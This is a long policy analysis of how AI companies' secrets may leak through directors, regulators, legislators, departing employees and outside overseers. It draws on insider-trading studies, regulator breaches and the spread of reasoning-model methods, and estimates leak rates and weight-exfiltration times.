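A director who sits on several boards can use what they learn at one company without disclosing it to anyone. *Insider Trading in Connected Firms During Trading Bans* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that British companies ban directors from trading the company's shares before major announcements, but the ban does not cover shares in other companies where they are directors. Goergen, Renneboog and Zhao examined 86,258 trades by insiders on the London Stock Exchange between 1999 and 2019. Directors with several seats made 35,109 of them, including 7,384 during a ban at another of their companies.

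A director who trades in one company during a ban at another may simply have had money to invest, so the trade does not prove misuse. But Oxford Law Blogs (2018) reports that share prices react more strongly to trades by well-connected directors, which suggests investors think these directors know more.

Akbas, Meschke and Wintoki (2016), in *Director networks and informed traders*, found that the gap in annual returns between the shares professional investors favoured most and least was 4 to 7.2 percentage points larger at companies with well-connected boards. Information passing between directors and traders could explain the difference, but so could other factors.

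An AI researcher who sits on the boards of two developers could pass know-how from one to the other without buying any shares, as could an evaluator that both developers use.

### How companies respond to a leaking director

A company usually responds to a leak first by investigating it. HP's case shows that someone outside the dispute should run the investigation, because a chair with suspicions about a colleague has a personal stake in the result. An outside law firm can interview the directors, ask for their phones and check the company's own records without resorting to impersonation, which HP's investigators used.

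If the investigation identifies the leaker, the board can censure them, which formally records its disapproval but leaves them in their seat, or ask them to resign, as HP asked Keyworth. Delaware law generally does not let a board remove one of its own members. Shareholders can vote a director out, or a court can remove one in limited cases, such as after a finding of disloyalty. Otherwise the board can decline to nominate the director again, as HP did with Keyworth, and wait for the term to end.

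A board that can't remove a director can still keep particular secrets from them. It can form a special committee of some of its members, with its own lawyers, to handle the sensitive matter. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware court accepted that a board could withhold a committee's legal advice from other directors if it formed the committee openly. It also accepted that a board could withhold legal advice from a director whose interests had clearly become opposed to the company's.

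These committees can shut out critics as well as leakers. A chief executive's allies could call a director who asks awkward questions a security risk, so the whole board should be told why anyone is excluded.

### Are boards safer, or only easier to investigate?

A board adds little risk to a secret that many employees already know. Ten directors have about a 0.13% chance of leaking it in a year at the lower estimate of 130 in a million per person, and about 1.3% at the higher estimate. The risk is larger if directors share what they learn. If three of them each tell five colleagues at the investor that appointed them, the group grows to 25 people and the chance of a leak to about 3.2% at the higher estimate.

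Nothing in the evidence shows that directors are more discreet than other people. They also see the most valuable information collected in the same papers, and Gupta needed only a short phone call to pass such information on.

A short list of insiders makes a leaker easier to identify, but only once someone suspects a leak. Goldman's directors knew who had been on each call, but exposing Gupta still took an FBI wiretap on someone else. Without suspicious trading to prompt an investigation, an AI company might never have a reason to check its directors' calls.

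### How much technical detail does a board need?

The failures that former OpenAI directors described in court concerned basic facts. Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it. Helen Toner, another former director, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the joint safety board that was supposed to review it. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not give directors complete information about safety risks. Musk's lawyers offered her testimony, and OpenAI contested his case. Directors could have checked whether a review had taken place without learning how to train a model.

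For most of its safety work, a board needs information of this kind, such as test results, the limits the company set for itself and any exceptions the company granted. The board committees that were promised in the White House accord could receive such reports without the methods behind them.

Spending is harder to separate from technical secrets. Directors have to approve the budget for a large training run, and the number of chips it needs is sensitive. They could instead approve a total for several projects, but then they would find it harder to tell whether a single run was wasteful or unusually risky.

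Directors who see only summaries also depend on whoever writes them, which is a problem if the writers are the executives the board is supposed to check. A company could let one or two directors, with an independent expert, read the underlying records on its premises and report their conclusions to the other directors. The full board could then check the executives, and only two or three more people would learn the training method.

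## How well do regulators and legislatures keep company secrets?

A company usually can't refuse to give sensitive information to a regulator that has the legal power to demand it. It also can't choose the regulator's staff or inspect its computers, and it can't move to another regulator after a leak. Bank and drug regulators have held company secrets for decades. Some of those secrets have leaked through hacked email, dishonest officials or careless talk, and governments have sometimes widened access to data after collecting it.

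### Hacked email at a bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, learned on 11 February 2025 that an administrator's account was interacting strangely with its staff's mailboxes. It cut off the intruders the next day. In its first public notice two weeks later, the OCC (2025) said that the incident involved a limited number of email accounts and that it had no indication of any impact on the financial sector. In April it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

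The hackers had been reading OCC email since June 2023 and had accessed more than 150,000 messages, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Tech Monitor. Banks regularly send the OCC reports on their cybersecurity and assessments of their vulnerabilities (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025, *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*). The OCC had not told the banks whether the hackers had taken any of these documents.

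Many banks first heard about the OCC breach from the press, according to S&P Global. The OCC wrote to bank chief executives on 14 April, two months after it found the intruders, when it was still working out what they had seen.

Unnamed people told Robertson and colleagues that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup did not, and a source told Banking Dive that it had never sent classified information by email. OCC examiners working in the banks' offices kept their access, so supervision continued. Still, a former OCC lawyer called the banks' move a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them. A regulator that leaks may therefore lose some of the information it needs.

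### Officials who misused their access

John Rogers was a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve's international finance division from 2010 to 2021. Prosecutors said he met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in 2017 and later gave her restricted information in hotel rooms in China while pretending to teach classes. He removed classification markings from documents before emailing them to his personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Advance knowledge of interest rate decisions could have earned China large profits on its holdings of US government debt.

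In February 2026 a jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to commit economic espionage but convicted him of making false statements to investigators, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case*. When investigators asked him in 2020 whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Fed, he answered "Never". The jury presumably believed that he had. In July a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison.

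Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used drug companies' secrets to trade their shares for years. He had access to the agency's internal system for tracking drug applications, so he could often tell whether the FDA was about to approve a drug. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that he traded before 27 announcements about 19 companies and gained more than $3.6 million, using seven brokerage accounts in other people's names. Investigators installed software on his office computer that captured images of his screen, and saw him read about a drug before he bought shares in its maker. He pleaded guilty in 2011 and received a five-year sentence. He is not known to have leaked the secrets.

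A 2014 case is closer to what AI companies fear. Jason Gross, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave confidential documents to Rohit Bansal, a former colleague who had joined Goldman Sachs. Some of the documents concerned a bank that Goldman was advising. Goldman paid penalties of $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and about $36 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. As with the PCAOB inspection lists that reached KPMG, the information passed between former colleagues, and the recipient's new employer could use it.

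### Talk and stray emails

On 3 October 2012, Medley Global Advisors, which sells research to investors, sent its clients a newsletter with confidential details of the Federal Reserve's September policy meeting. The Fed published the official minutes the next day. Its internal review did not establish who had talked to Medley.

In April 2017 Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond and admitted that he had spoken to Medley's analyst the day before the newsletter appeared. He said the analyst had brought up a confidential detail and that he had not refused to comment, which she could have taken as confirmation. He also admitted that he had not disclosed this during the Fed's first inquiry. Prosecutors did not charge him. Nobody has publicly identified who gave the analyst the detail before she called Lacker.

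An official can leak a secret by confirming a guess. For example, if an analyst has guessed how many chips an AI company used for a training run, an awkward pause from an official who knows the number may be enough.

Some leaks are mistakes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks and lenders. According to its inspector general's *The CFPB Can Improve Its Safeguards for Protecting Confidential Supervisory Information* (2025), the bureau's supervision and enforcement division had 16 breaches of confidential information between January 2022 and April 2024. Almost half were inadvertent. In one, a manager sent a financial institution a document request that included another institution's confidential information.

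The most serious breach in that period involved an examiner who forwarded about 65 emails to a personal account over a year. The emails contained confidential information on 46 institutions and personal data on about 256,000 consumers. The examiner had files from examinations unrelated to their own work, and several interviewees could not say for certain why. One CFPB regional office wrote to the affected institutions and others telephoned, while managers decided that some institutions did not need to know.

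If the division had 800 staff (a guess), 16 breaches in 28 months would put *p*, the leak rate per person, at about 0.9% per year, roughly 18 times the high estimate for people with security clearances. Much of the difference probably arises because the CFPB counted small mistakes that staff reported internally, while the figures for clearance holders mostly cover spies and leaks serious enough to refer to prosecutors.

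### Access that widens after the data are handed over

A regulator or government department can also give more people access to information after a company supplies it. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut costs and modernise federal technology. He ordered agencies to give its staff prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems.

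GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems at the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments. The bureau also mistakenly gave him permission to change and delete data in one of them, though GAO found no evidence that he did. He sent payment information to DOGE staff at another agency without encrypting it or getting approval. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked, and its software was not set up to block unencrypted payment data.

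That email may have exposed personal information about more than 350 people, according to the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026). A second DOGE employee had no login but could ask bureau staff to show him any payment data he wanted, and the bureau could not produce a list of what he had seen. In June 2026 the Treasury's own inspector general gave a more favourable assessment in *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), but also found weaknesses.

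The Treasury data were payment records, not trade secrets. DOGE's access to the CFPB raised a more commercial concern. The bureau held confidential information about payment companies, and Elon Musk, who was then leading the DOGE effort, planned to offer payments through his company X. The Record, a news site, reported this concern in 2025 but did not establish that anyone had passed on a competitor's secrets.

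An AI company that gives information to a safety institute faces a similar uncertainty. It can judge the people who receive the information today, but a later government may let other officials see it too.

### Do legislators leak more than officials?

Executive officials have often argued that Congress can't keep secrets. Oliver North, a White House aide, told the congressional inquiry into the Iran-Contra affair in 1987 that leaks from Congress had revealed details of how American forces intercepted the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. *Newsweek* then reported that North himself had been its source.

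Some leaks did come from Congress. In 1976 the journalist Daniel Schorr obtained the House Pike Committee's secret report on the intelligence agencies, and a House investigation could not find his source. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unpublished draft report. In 2018 James Wolfe, that committee's former head of security, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. There have also been covert leaks. Historians who used Soviet intelligence files reported in 1999 that Samuel Dickstein, a New York congressman, had taken money from Soviet intelligence in the late 1930s.

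Many executive officials also leak. In a survey that the Harvard researcher Martin Linsky published in 1986, about 42% of senior federal officials said they had leaked to the press at least once. No comparable survey of legislators seems to exist. In the Stellar Wind case, 60 of the 3,033 people cleared were in Congress, and the two publicly known sources had both worked for executive agencies.

We can't calculate a leak rate for legislators from these cases, because nobody has counted how many secrets legislators received and kept. The cases suggest that committees differ greatly. The Senate's Church Committee investigated the same agencies as the Pike Committee at about the same time and had far fewer leaks. The evidence doesn't support the claim that legislators leak more often than executive officials who know the same secrets.

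But legislators can also publish secrets legally. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of his subcommittee. Companies have lost secrets this way too. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the founder of a company that was suing Facebook. It published about 250 pages, although a California court had ordered the documents sealed. An AI company that gives a committee a training method therefore has to consider that the committee may vote to publish it, as well as the risk of a leak.

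### What the law requires of officials

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. A convicted official must lose their job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Prosecutions are rare, so most officials may worry more about dismissal than prison.

Companies also worry that competitors or journalists will use freedom-of-information laws to get their secrets. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A separate exemption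 covers bank examination reports.

The European Union's rules on public access to documents protect commercial interests, but officials must release a document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. British law includes a similar public-interest test for trade secrets.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete data they no longer need. The article refers to exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, which protects some disclosures of wrongdoing. Article 78 sets no criminal penalty for officials who leak, so punishment depends on staff rules and national law.

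These laws can deter officials from selling or publishing secrets, but they do little to prevent misaddressed emails and nothing to stop foreign hackers.

### Security at the public AI bodies

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, will hold sensitive documents from several competitors. Companies that signed the safety chapter of its code of practice agreed to give it reports on their most capable models and unredacted copies of their safety frameworks. They make formal submissions through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document transfer system. This is safer than ordinary email, but it doesn't show who can open a document once it arrives or how well the Commission protects its stored copy.

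Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and tests models before release. Its job advertisements have required a basic check of identity, employment history and criminal record, and have preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check. These checks are lighter than the vetting for top-secret work, although some posts require stricter vetting.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Department of Commerce, so the Trade Secrets Act covers its staff. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given details of its safeguards, including documented vulnerabilities, to the center and its British counterpart.

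An institute can do much of its work without a copy of the weights, but its notes, test results and correspondence with the company are on government systems. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the email of the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen an AI company's secrets from any of the three bodies. None of the three appears to have published an independent audit of how it protects company information, so outsiders can't tell whether the lack of evidence reflects good security, good luck or undetected theft.

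### People or computers?

Hacking is the larger risk for most documents that a regulator stores. Hackers have broken into at least three American financial regulators besides the OCC since 2010. A House committee reported in 2016 that intruders, probably from China, had been inside computers at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation between 2010 and 2013. In 2013 the Federal Reserve confirmed that intruders had taken bank executives' contact details from one of its websites, and Reuters later reported that the Fed's Board had detected more than 50 cyber breaches between 2011 and 2015. In 2016 hackers took unpublished earnings reports from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used them to make more than $4 million.

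Only the hacks at the OCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission are publicly known to have exposed companies' confidential information. That is two such hacks at five regulators, including the CFPB, in about 15 years, or 2.7% per regulator per year (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 10%). This is a crude estimate of *r*, the leak rate for an organisation's copy. It may be too low, because some hacks are probably still undiscovered and the intruders at the other regulators may have read more than has been reported. But a hacker may not find every company's files, so the risk to any one company is smaller.

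At the high estimate for people with security clearances, about 55 officials would together match a 2.7% risk from the regulator's computers. At the rate estimated for the CFPB's staff, three officials would match it, though most of their mistakes would probably do little harm. The OCC hackers also got into more than 100 accounts, while Rogers could pass on only what he had seen or copied himself.

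Storing no copy of a company's information does less to protect a secret that officials can remember. Liang needed to know only whether a drug would be approved, and Medley's clients wanted a few facts about a meeting. An official could just as easily pass on an AI company's chip count or the reason a training method works.

In 2026 the inspector general rated the information security programs at the Fed and the CFPB as no longer effective, according to Orrick's *OIG reports declining cybersecurity maturity ratings at the Fed and the CFPB* (2026). National Mortgage News' *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs* reported that users at the Fed had access to more sensitive information than their examinations seemed to require. Unnecessary access lets a dishonest official take more files, and it exposes the same files to a hacker who steals that official's password.

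## Why do algorithmic insights leak differently from model weights and documents?

Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are as easy to remember as the drug approvals that Liang, the FDA chemist, traded on. Access lists and download alerts protect files but do little to stop someone repeating an idea. The risk added by each new recipient therefore depends on what that recipient learns.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts in AI and security how an attacker might obtain an algorithmic insight. The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. Some of the experts said the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

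| | Model weights | Documents and code | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One to several terabytes | Kilobytes to gigabytes | From one sentence to a large body of code |
| Can one person remember it? | No | Only the main points | Yes, if it is short |
| Does copying leave a log? | Usually, if the weights stay on monitored servers | Often, but a photograph of a screen leaves none | Not if people pass it on by talking |
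| Can the owner prove theft? | Yes, if investigators find the copy | Usually, if investigators find the files | Rarely, because a rival may have had the same idea |
| What does a thief need to use it? | Enough chips to run the model | Depends on the contents | Chips, data and skilled engineers |
| How long does it stay valuable? | Until better models are available, often months | Days to years | Weeks to years |

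Algorithmic insights, model weights and documents overlap. A training method may exist in code, in an internal report and in the memories of the people who developed it, so a thief could get it from any of the three. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

Stolen weights work immediately for a thief with enough chips, but a stolen insight is useless until someone applies it to a model. A thief who can't do that could still sell it to someone who can. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, argued in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that AI secrets are easy for others to reuse because they are code, whereas someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware. Reuse is easy for a rival developer that already has the chips, but much harder for anyone else.

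### Moving a terabyte and saying a sentence

Companies seldom publish the size of their closed models, but some model sizes are known. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about 1 trillion parameters (weights). Kimi K3, whose weights are free to download, has 2.8 trillion, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog. If each weight takes one byte, the files are about 1 and 2.8 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so the time to send a file is its size in bytes times eight, divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

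| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 259 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 62 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 37 minutes |

An invented example of a training idea is "Sort the training problems by how often the current model fails them, and skip any that it always gets right or always gets wrong." Those 24 words take about ten seconds to say and fill 130 bytes as text. The smaller weights file is nearly 8 billion times larger, and reading its trillion numbers aloud at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

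The size of the weights protects them only if the owner limits how fast data can leave. At the top speed in the table, the theft could be over before anyone reacted, and a thief who could plug a fast portable drive into the right machine would need about 17 minutes. Limits on outgoing data can stretch the transfer from minutes to weeks, which gives the security team time to notice, but they don't slow down someone who explains an algorithmic insight in conversation.

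A sentence describing an algorithmic idea is worth little on its own, since researchers have many such ideas and most don't work. An insider could add the valuable part in another few seconds, by saying something like "we tried it on a full-size model and it halved the computing".

### Changing jobs

Engineers who change employers have to leave their files behind, but they still remember what they learned. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that staff who change jobs spread information, and that the law can only partly prevent this because it is hard to define exactly where one item of information ends and a similar one begins.

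The experts in the RAND study thought that even the weakest attackers, such as one person with a few days and $1,000, could exploit a former employee, though their ratings are opinions rather than counts of actual leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary, which seems especially likely with knowledge of failures. A new recruit who tells a team "we spent three months on that and it stopped working on larger models" may have saved the team three months of work without describing any secret method.

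Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) found that American semiconductor companies with a record of suing over patents lost less knowledge when their inventors left, even in California, where engineers traded knowledge openly. A company that keeps a training method secret instead of patenting it would have a weaker basis for such a suit.

### Conversations and interviews

Engineers sometimes share know-how with competitors on purpose. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) reports that engineers in at least one industry were almost uniformly willing to help colleagues at rival firms whom they had met at conferences and elsewhere. They typically refused to share information that was vital to their company, but shared what was merely useful and expected help in return. The company might gain as much from these exchanges as it lost. But each engineer decides alone what counts as vital, and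 someone who works on one part of a training system may misjudge how much a detail is worth to a competitor.

Spies can use the same habits to draw out information through conversation that seems innocent, which security specialists call elicitation. In one scenario from OpenAI's staff training, according to Mint, a stranger who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground makes small talk with an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards and not to wear its logo outside the office. US authorities have since charged an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record audio through a device behind a television in a conference room. His lawyer noted that the charge concerns illegal recording, and that prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

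In a job interview, a competitor can legitimately ask about someone's work. If an interviewer asks how a candidate stopped a large training run from becoming unstable, a good answer shows that the candidate is competent and may also give away the method, whether or not the candidate gets the job. The interviewing company can also leak its own secrets. If it asks several candidates about the same unusual technique, they may guess that the company is using it. Nobody appears to have counted how often either kind of leak happens.

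### Clues from the product

Competitors can learn some insights without contact with insiders. A model's answers, response times and test scores can give clues to its design, and researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which can copy some of that model's ability without revealing how the original developer produced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can easily spot some techniques, such as getting a model to reason at length before answering, but may see no sign of a subtle training trick.

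Even a hint that something works is useful, because it shortens the search. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. If the team tests them in random order, it will take 10.5 months on average to find the one that works. If the team learns from a remark at a conference that the answer concerns the order of the training data, and only four of the ideas do, the average falls to 2.5 months. This is why Anthropic worried that explaining its speed-up would give others a "roadmap", even if the explanation contained no code.

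Rivals also find the same insights on their own, because they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run into the same obstacles. This isn't a leak, but it shrinks the first developer's lead just as much.

### How quickly rivals catch up

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon their rivals learned about their research. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year. If a product took three years to develop, competitors typically heard about it before the work was half finished.

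Citation-based estimates of the delay are longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the most common delay before one firm's scientific papers were cited by another, and found that it averaged 3.3 years. The same method gave 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time the second firm needed to do its own work and publish it, so that firm probably knew of the idea much earlier.

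AI methods seem to spread faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI described the general approach but withheld the training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November. In January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining how the model was trained.

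Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months. The newer estimate uses an index that combines many tests. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Evidence | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical delay |
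|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Decision to develop a product or process | Rivals know of the decision | 12–18 months |
| *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* | A firm publishes a paper | Another firm cites it | 3.3 years |
| o1 and R1 | OpenAI releases a preview | DeepSeek publishes weights and method | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Release of a closed model | An open model reaches a similar score | 4 months |

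The four-month figure may be too short for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026 and at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and argued that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, which would explain part of the difference.

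Matching a score is also easier than matching a product. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that it took until the summer of 2026 for open models to be able to do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. This is the judgement of commercial analysts, but it fits a pattern in which the main idea spreads within months and the skill to use it well takes longer.

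### Why these delays don't measure leaks

None of this evidence is enough to distinguish a leak from a rediscovery, because in both cases a rival ends up using the same method. For example, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it could have developed R1's method with little more than OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. But OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation from its models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the reasons for DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on copied OpenAI reasoning. Someone with inside knowledge could also have helped, though there is no public evidence of that.

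It is also hard to say when to start measuring the delay. OpenAI knew its method worked before it released o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which it later linked to the company's work on reasoning. Counting from that report gives a delay of about 14 months instead of four. Only the longer figure includes the time when a leak from inside OpenAI would have helped a rival most.

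A rival that learns an insight on the first day may still need months to get the chips and train a model, so the delay before it catches up also reflects how much computing power it has. Each new model combines many insights, some of them public, so the date when an open model catches up does not show when its developers learned any particular insight.

Mansfield's survey has a different limitation. He asked firms when rivals had the information, however they got it, so some of the delays could reflect lawful methods such as taking a product apart. His results also depend on what firms knew about their competitors, and firms could not report thefts they never noticed.

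The delays suggest a rough upper limit on how often insiders leak. An average delay of four months corresponds to rivals learning insights at a rate of three a year. If 500 people knew each insight (a guess) and rivals always learned it through a leak from one of them, the leak rate would be 0.6% per person per year. If rivals learned each insight two months earlier and spent those months training a model, the limit would be 1.2%. The true rate is lower if rivals rediscovered any of the insights themselves. Even the 0.6% limit is about 12 times the high estimate for people with security clearances, so it rules out little.

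### What one more recipient costs

An insight that rivals are about to find anyway loses little if one more person knows it. Let λ be the rate per year at which a rival would otherwise get the insight, whether by rediscovery or through a leak from someone who already knows it. If that rate is constant, the owner can expect to keep its lead for 1/λ years. A newcomer with leak rate *p* shortens this to 1/(λ + p), so the expected loss is

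1/λ − 1/(λ + p) ≈ p/λ²

The loss is roughly *p* times the square of the expected lead. The table uses the illustrative leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per year.

| Expected lead without the newcomer | Chance that the newcomer's leak comes first | Expected loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.03% | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 9 hours |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 9 days |

A lead that is 15 times longer makes the expected loss about 225 times larger. An estimate based only on the number of recipients therefore overstates the risk to short-lived insights and understates it for the few that last. The expected loss is an average. In most cases the owner loses nothing, and in rare cases the owner loses most of the remaining lead.

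The calculation covers only the owner's competitive lead. Some insights could also help people do harm, for example by making it cheap to add dangerous abilities to a model that anyone can download. A leak of such an insight to a new group can do damage even after every major developer knows the method, so its short commercial life doesn't justify sharing it freely. The formula also treats all rivals alike, although a leak to a rival without enough chips may not reduce the owner's lead.

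### Know-how that is hard to pass on

Tacit know-how, which people learn by doing, is hard to leak even when a recipient wants to leak it. An example is recognising from a few early measurements that a training run is going wrong. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. He found that no team succeeded using written instructions alone, and that the successful teams had been in contact with people who had already built one.

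The number of people who have read about a method is a poor guide to the risk that this kind of know-how will leak. An auditor who spends a week with the training records could pass on the main idea, but probably not the ability to make it work. An engineer who has carried out several large training runs can pass on that ability by joining a competitor, and a group of engineers who move together can pass on more. An embedded evaluator is somewhere in between, because months of watching the work would teach them some of the skill.

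Rivals could need less experience of their own to use an insight as companies write more of their tacit know-how into code and AI systems do more of the research. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might also show a method to an employee who has no permission to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that this risk is a growing concern among security staff at the leading developers.

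### The case that a few insights matter most

Some people argue that the most important insights need stronger protection than any model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the coming algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought developers had to secure these breakthroughs years before the weights of the most advanced models, because they were already inventing the methods for those models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code.

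Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a reason why this might be true. Newer models will soon overtake a stolen model, but a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers and made language models much more useful as assistants. Someone who had it before everyone else could have applied it to each new generation of models.

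The opposing argument is that many thieves can't build models at all. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a leading training run costs close to $1 billion and needs chips that US export controls try to keep from rival countries. A government that lacks the money or chips could find a finished model far more attractive than a method. But it would have to steal the model before release to catch up with the leading developers rather than stay months behind.

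Past progress gives a rough check on Aschenbrenner's numbers. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, all the insights from four months of work are worth about as much as having 40% more computing. Matching a cluster ten times larger would take about 27 months of progress, and matching one a hundred times larger would take about 53. A single secret could be worth that much only if it were a rare breakthrough or if rivals took years to find it.

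Aschenbrenner expected reinforcement learning to be part of the next breakthrough, so the reasoning methods behind o1 were close to what he had in mind. They proved very valuable, which supports him, but DeepSeek published a working version about four months after the o1 preview. It is therefore unclear from this episode whether an earlier leak would have changed much.

A company may also not know which insights belong in this small group. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their method for learning from human feedback in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made its value clear.

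## How much risk do outside overseers add, and when is it worth taking?

An outside overseer adds much less risk to a secret that 2,000 employees can read than to one that 30 people know. A company therefore can't judge the added leak risk without knowing who already has access. Reports in 2026 suggest that more people had access at OpenAI and Anthropic than the companies intended.

### What employees and intruders could already reach

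OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some employees had worried about this for years. They said the company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on Slack, its workplace chat.

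OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code or the model weights. But people familiar with OpenAI's architecture called the monorepo a large store of the company's "algorithmic secrets", according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*. If both accounts are right, an ordinary engineer could have learned many of the company's insights, though perhaps not the ones it guards most closely.

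An intruder had taken details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal discussions by April 2023. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told the staff and the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the police because they did not think a foreign government was involved. The public found out in July 2024. OpenAI said the intrusion reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, the damage was limited, but any employee could have read the same messages.

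The recording device found in an OpenAI conference room in 2026 is a different kind of exposure, because the accused engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, was not allowed into the room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's security team found the thumb-sized recorder on 30 September. Prosecutors say staff found a similar device in Alfozan's bag five days later (National Herald, *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*). A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

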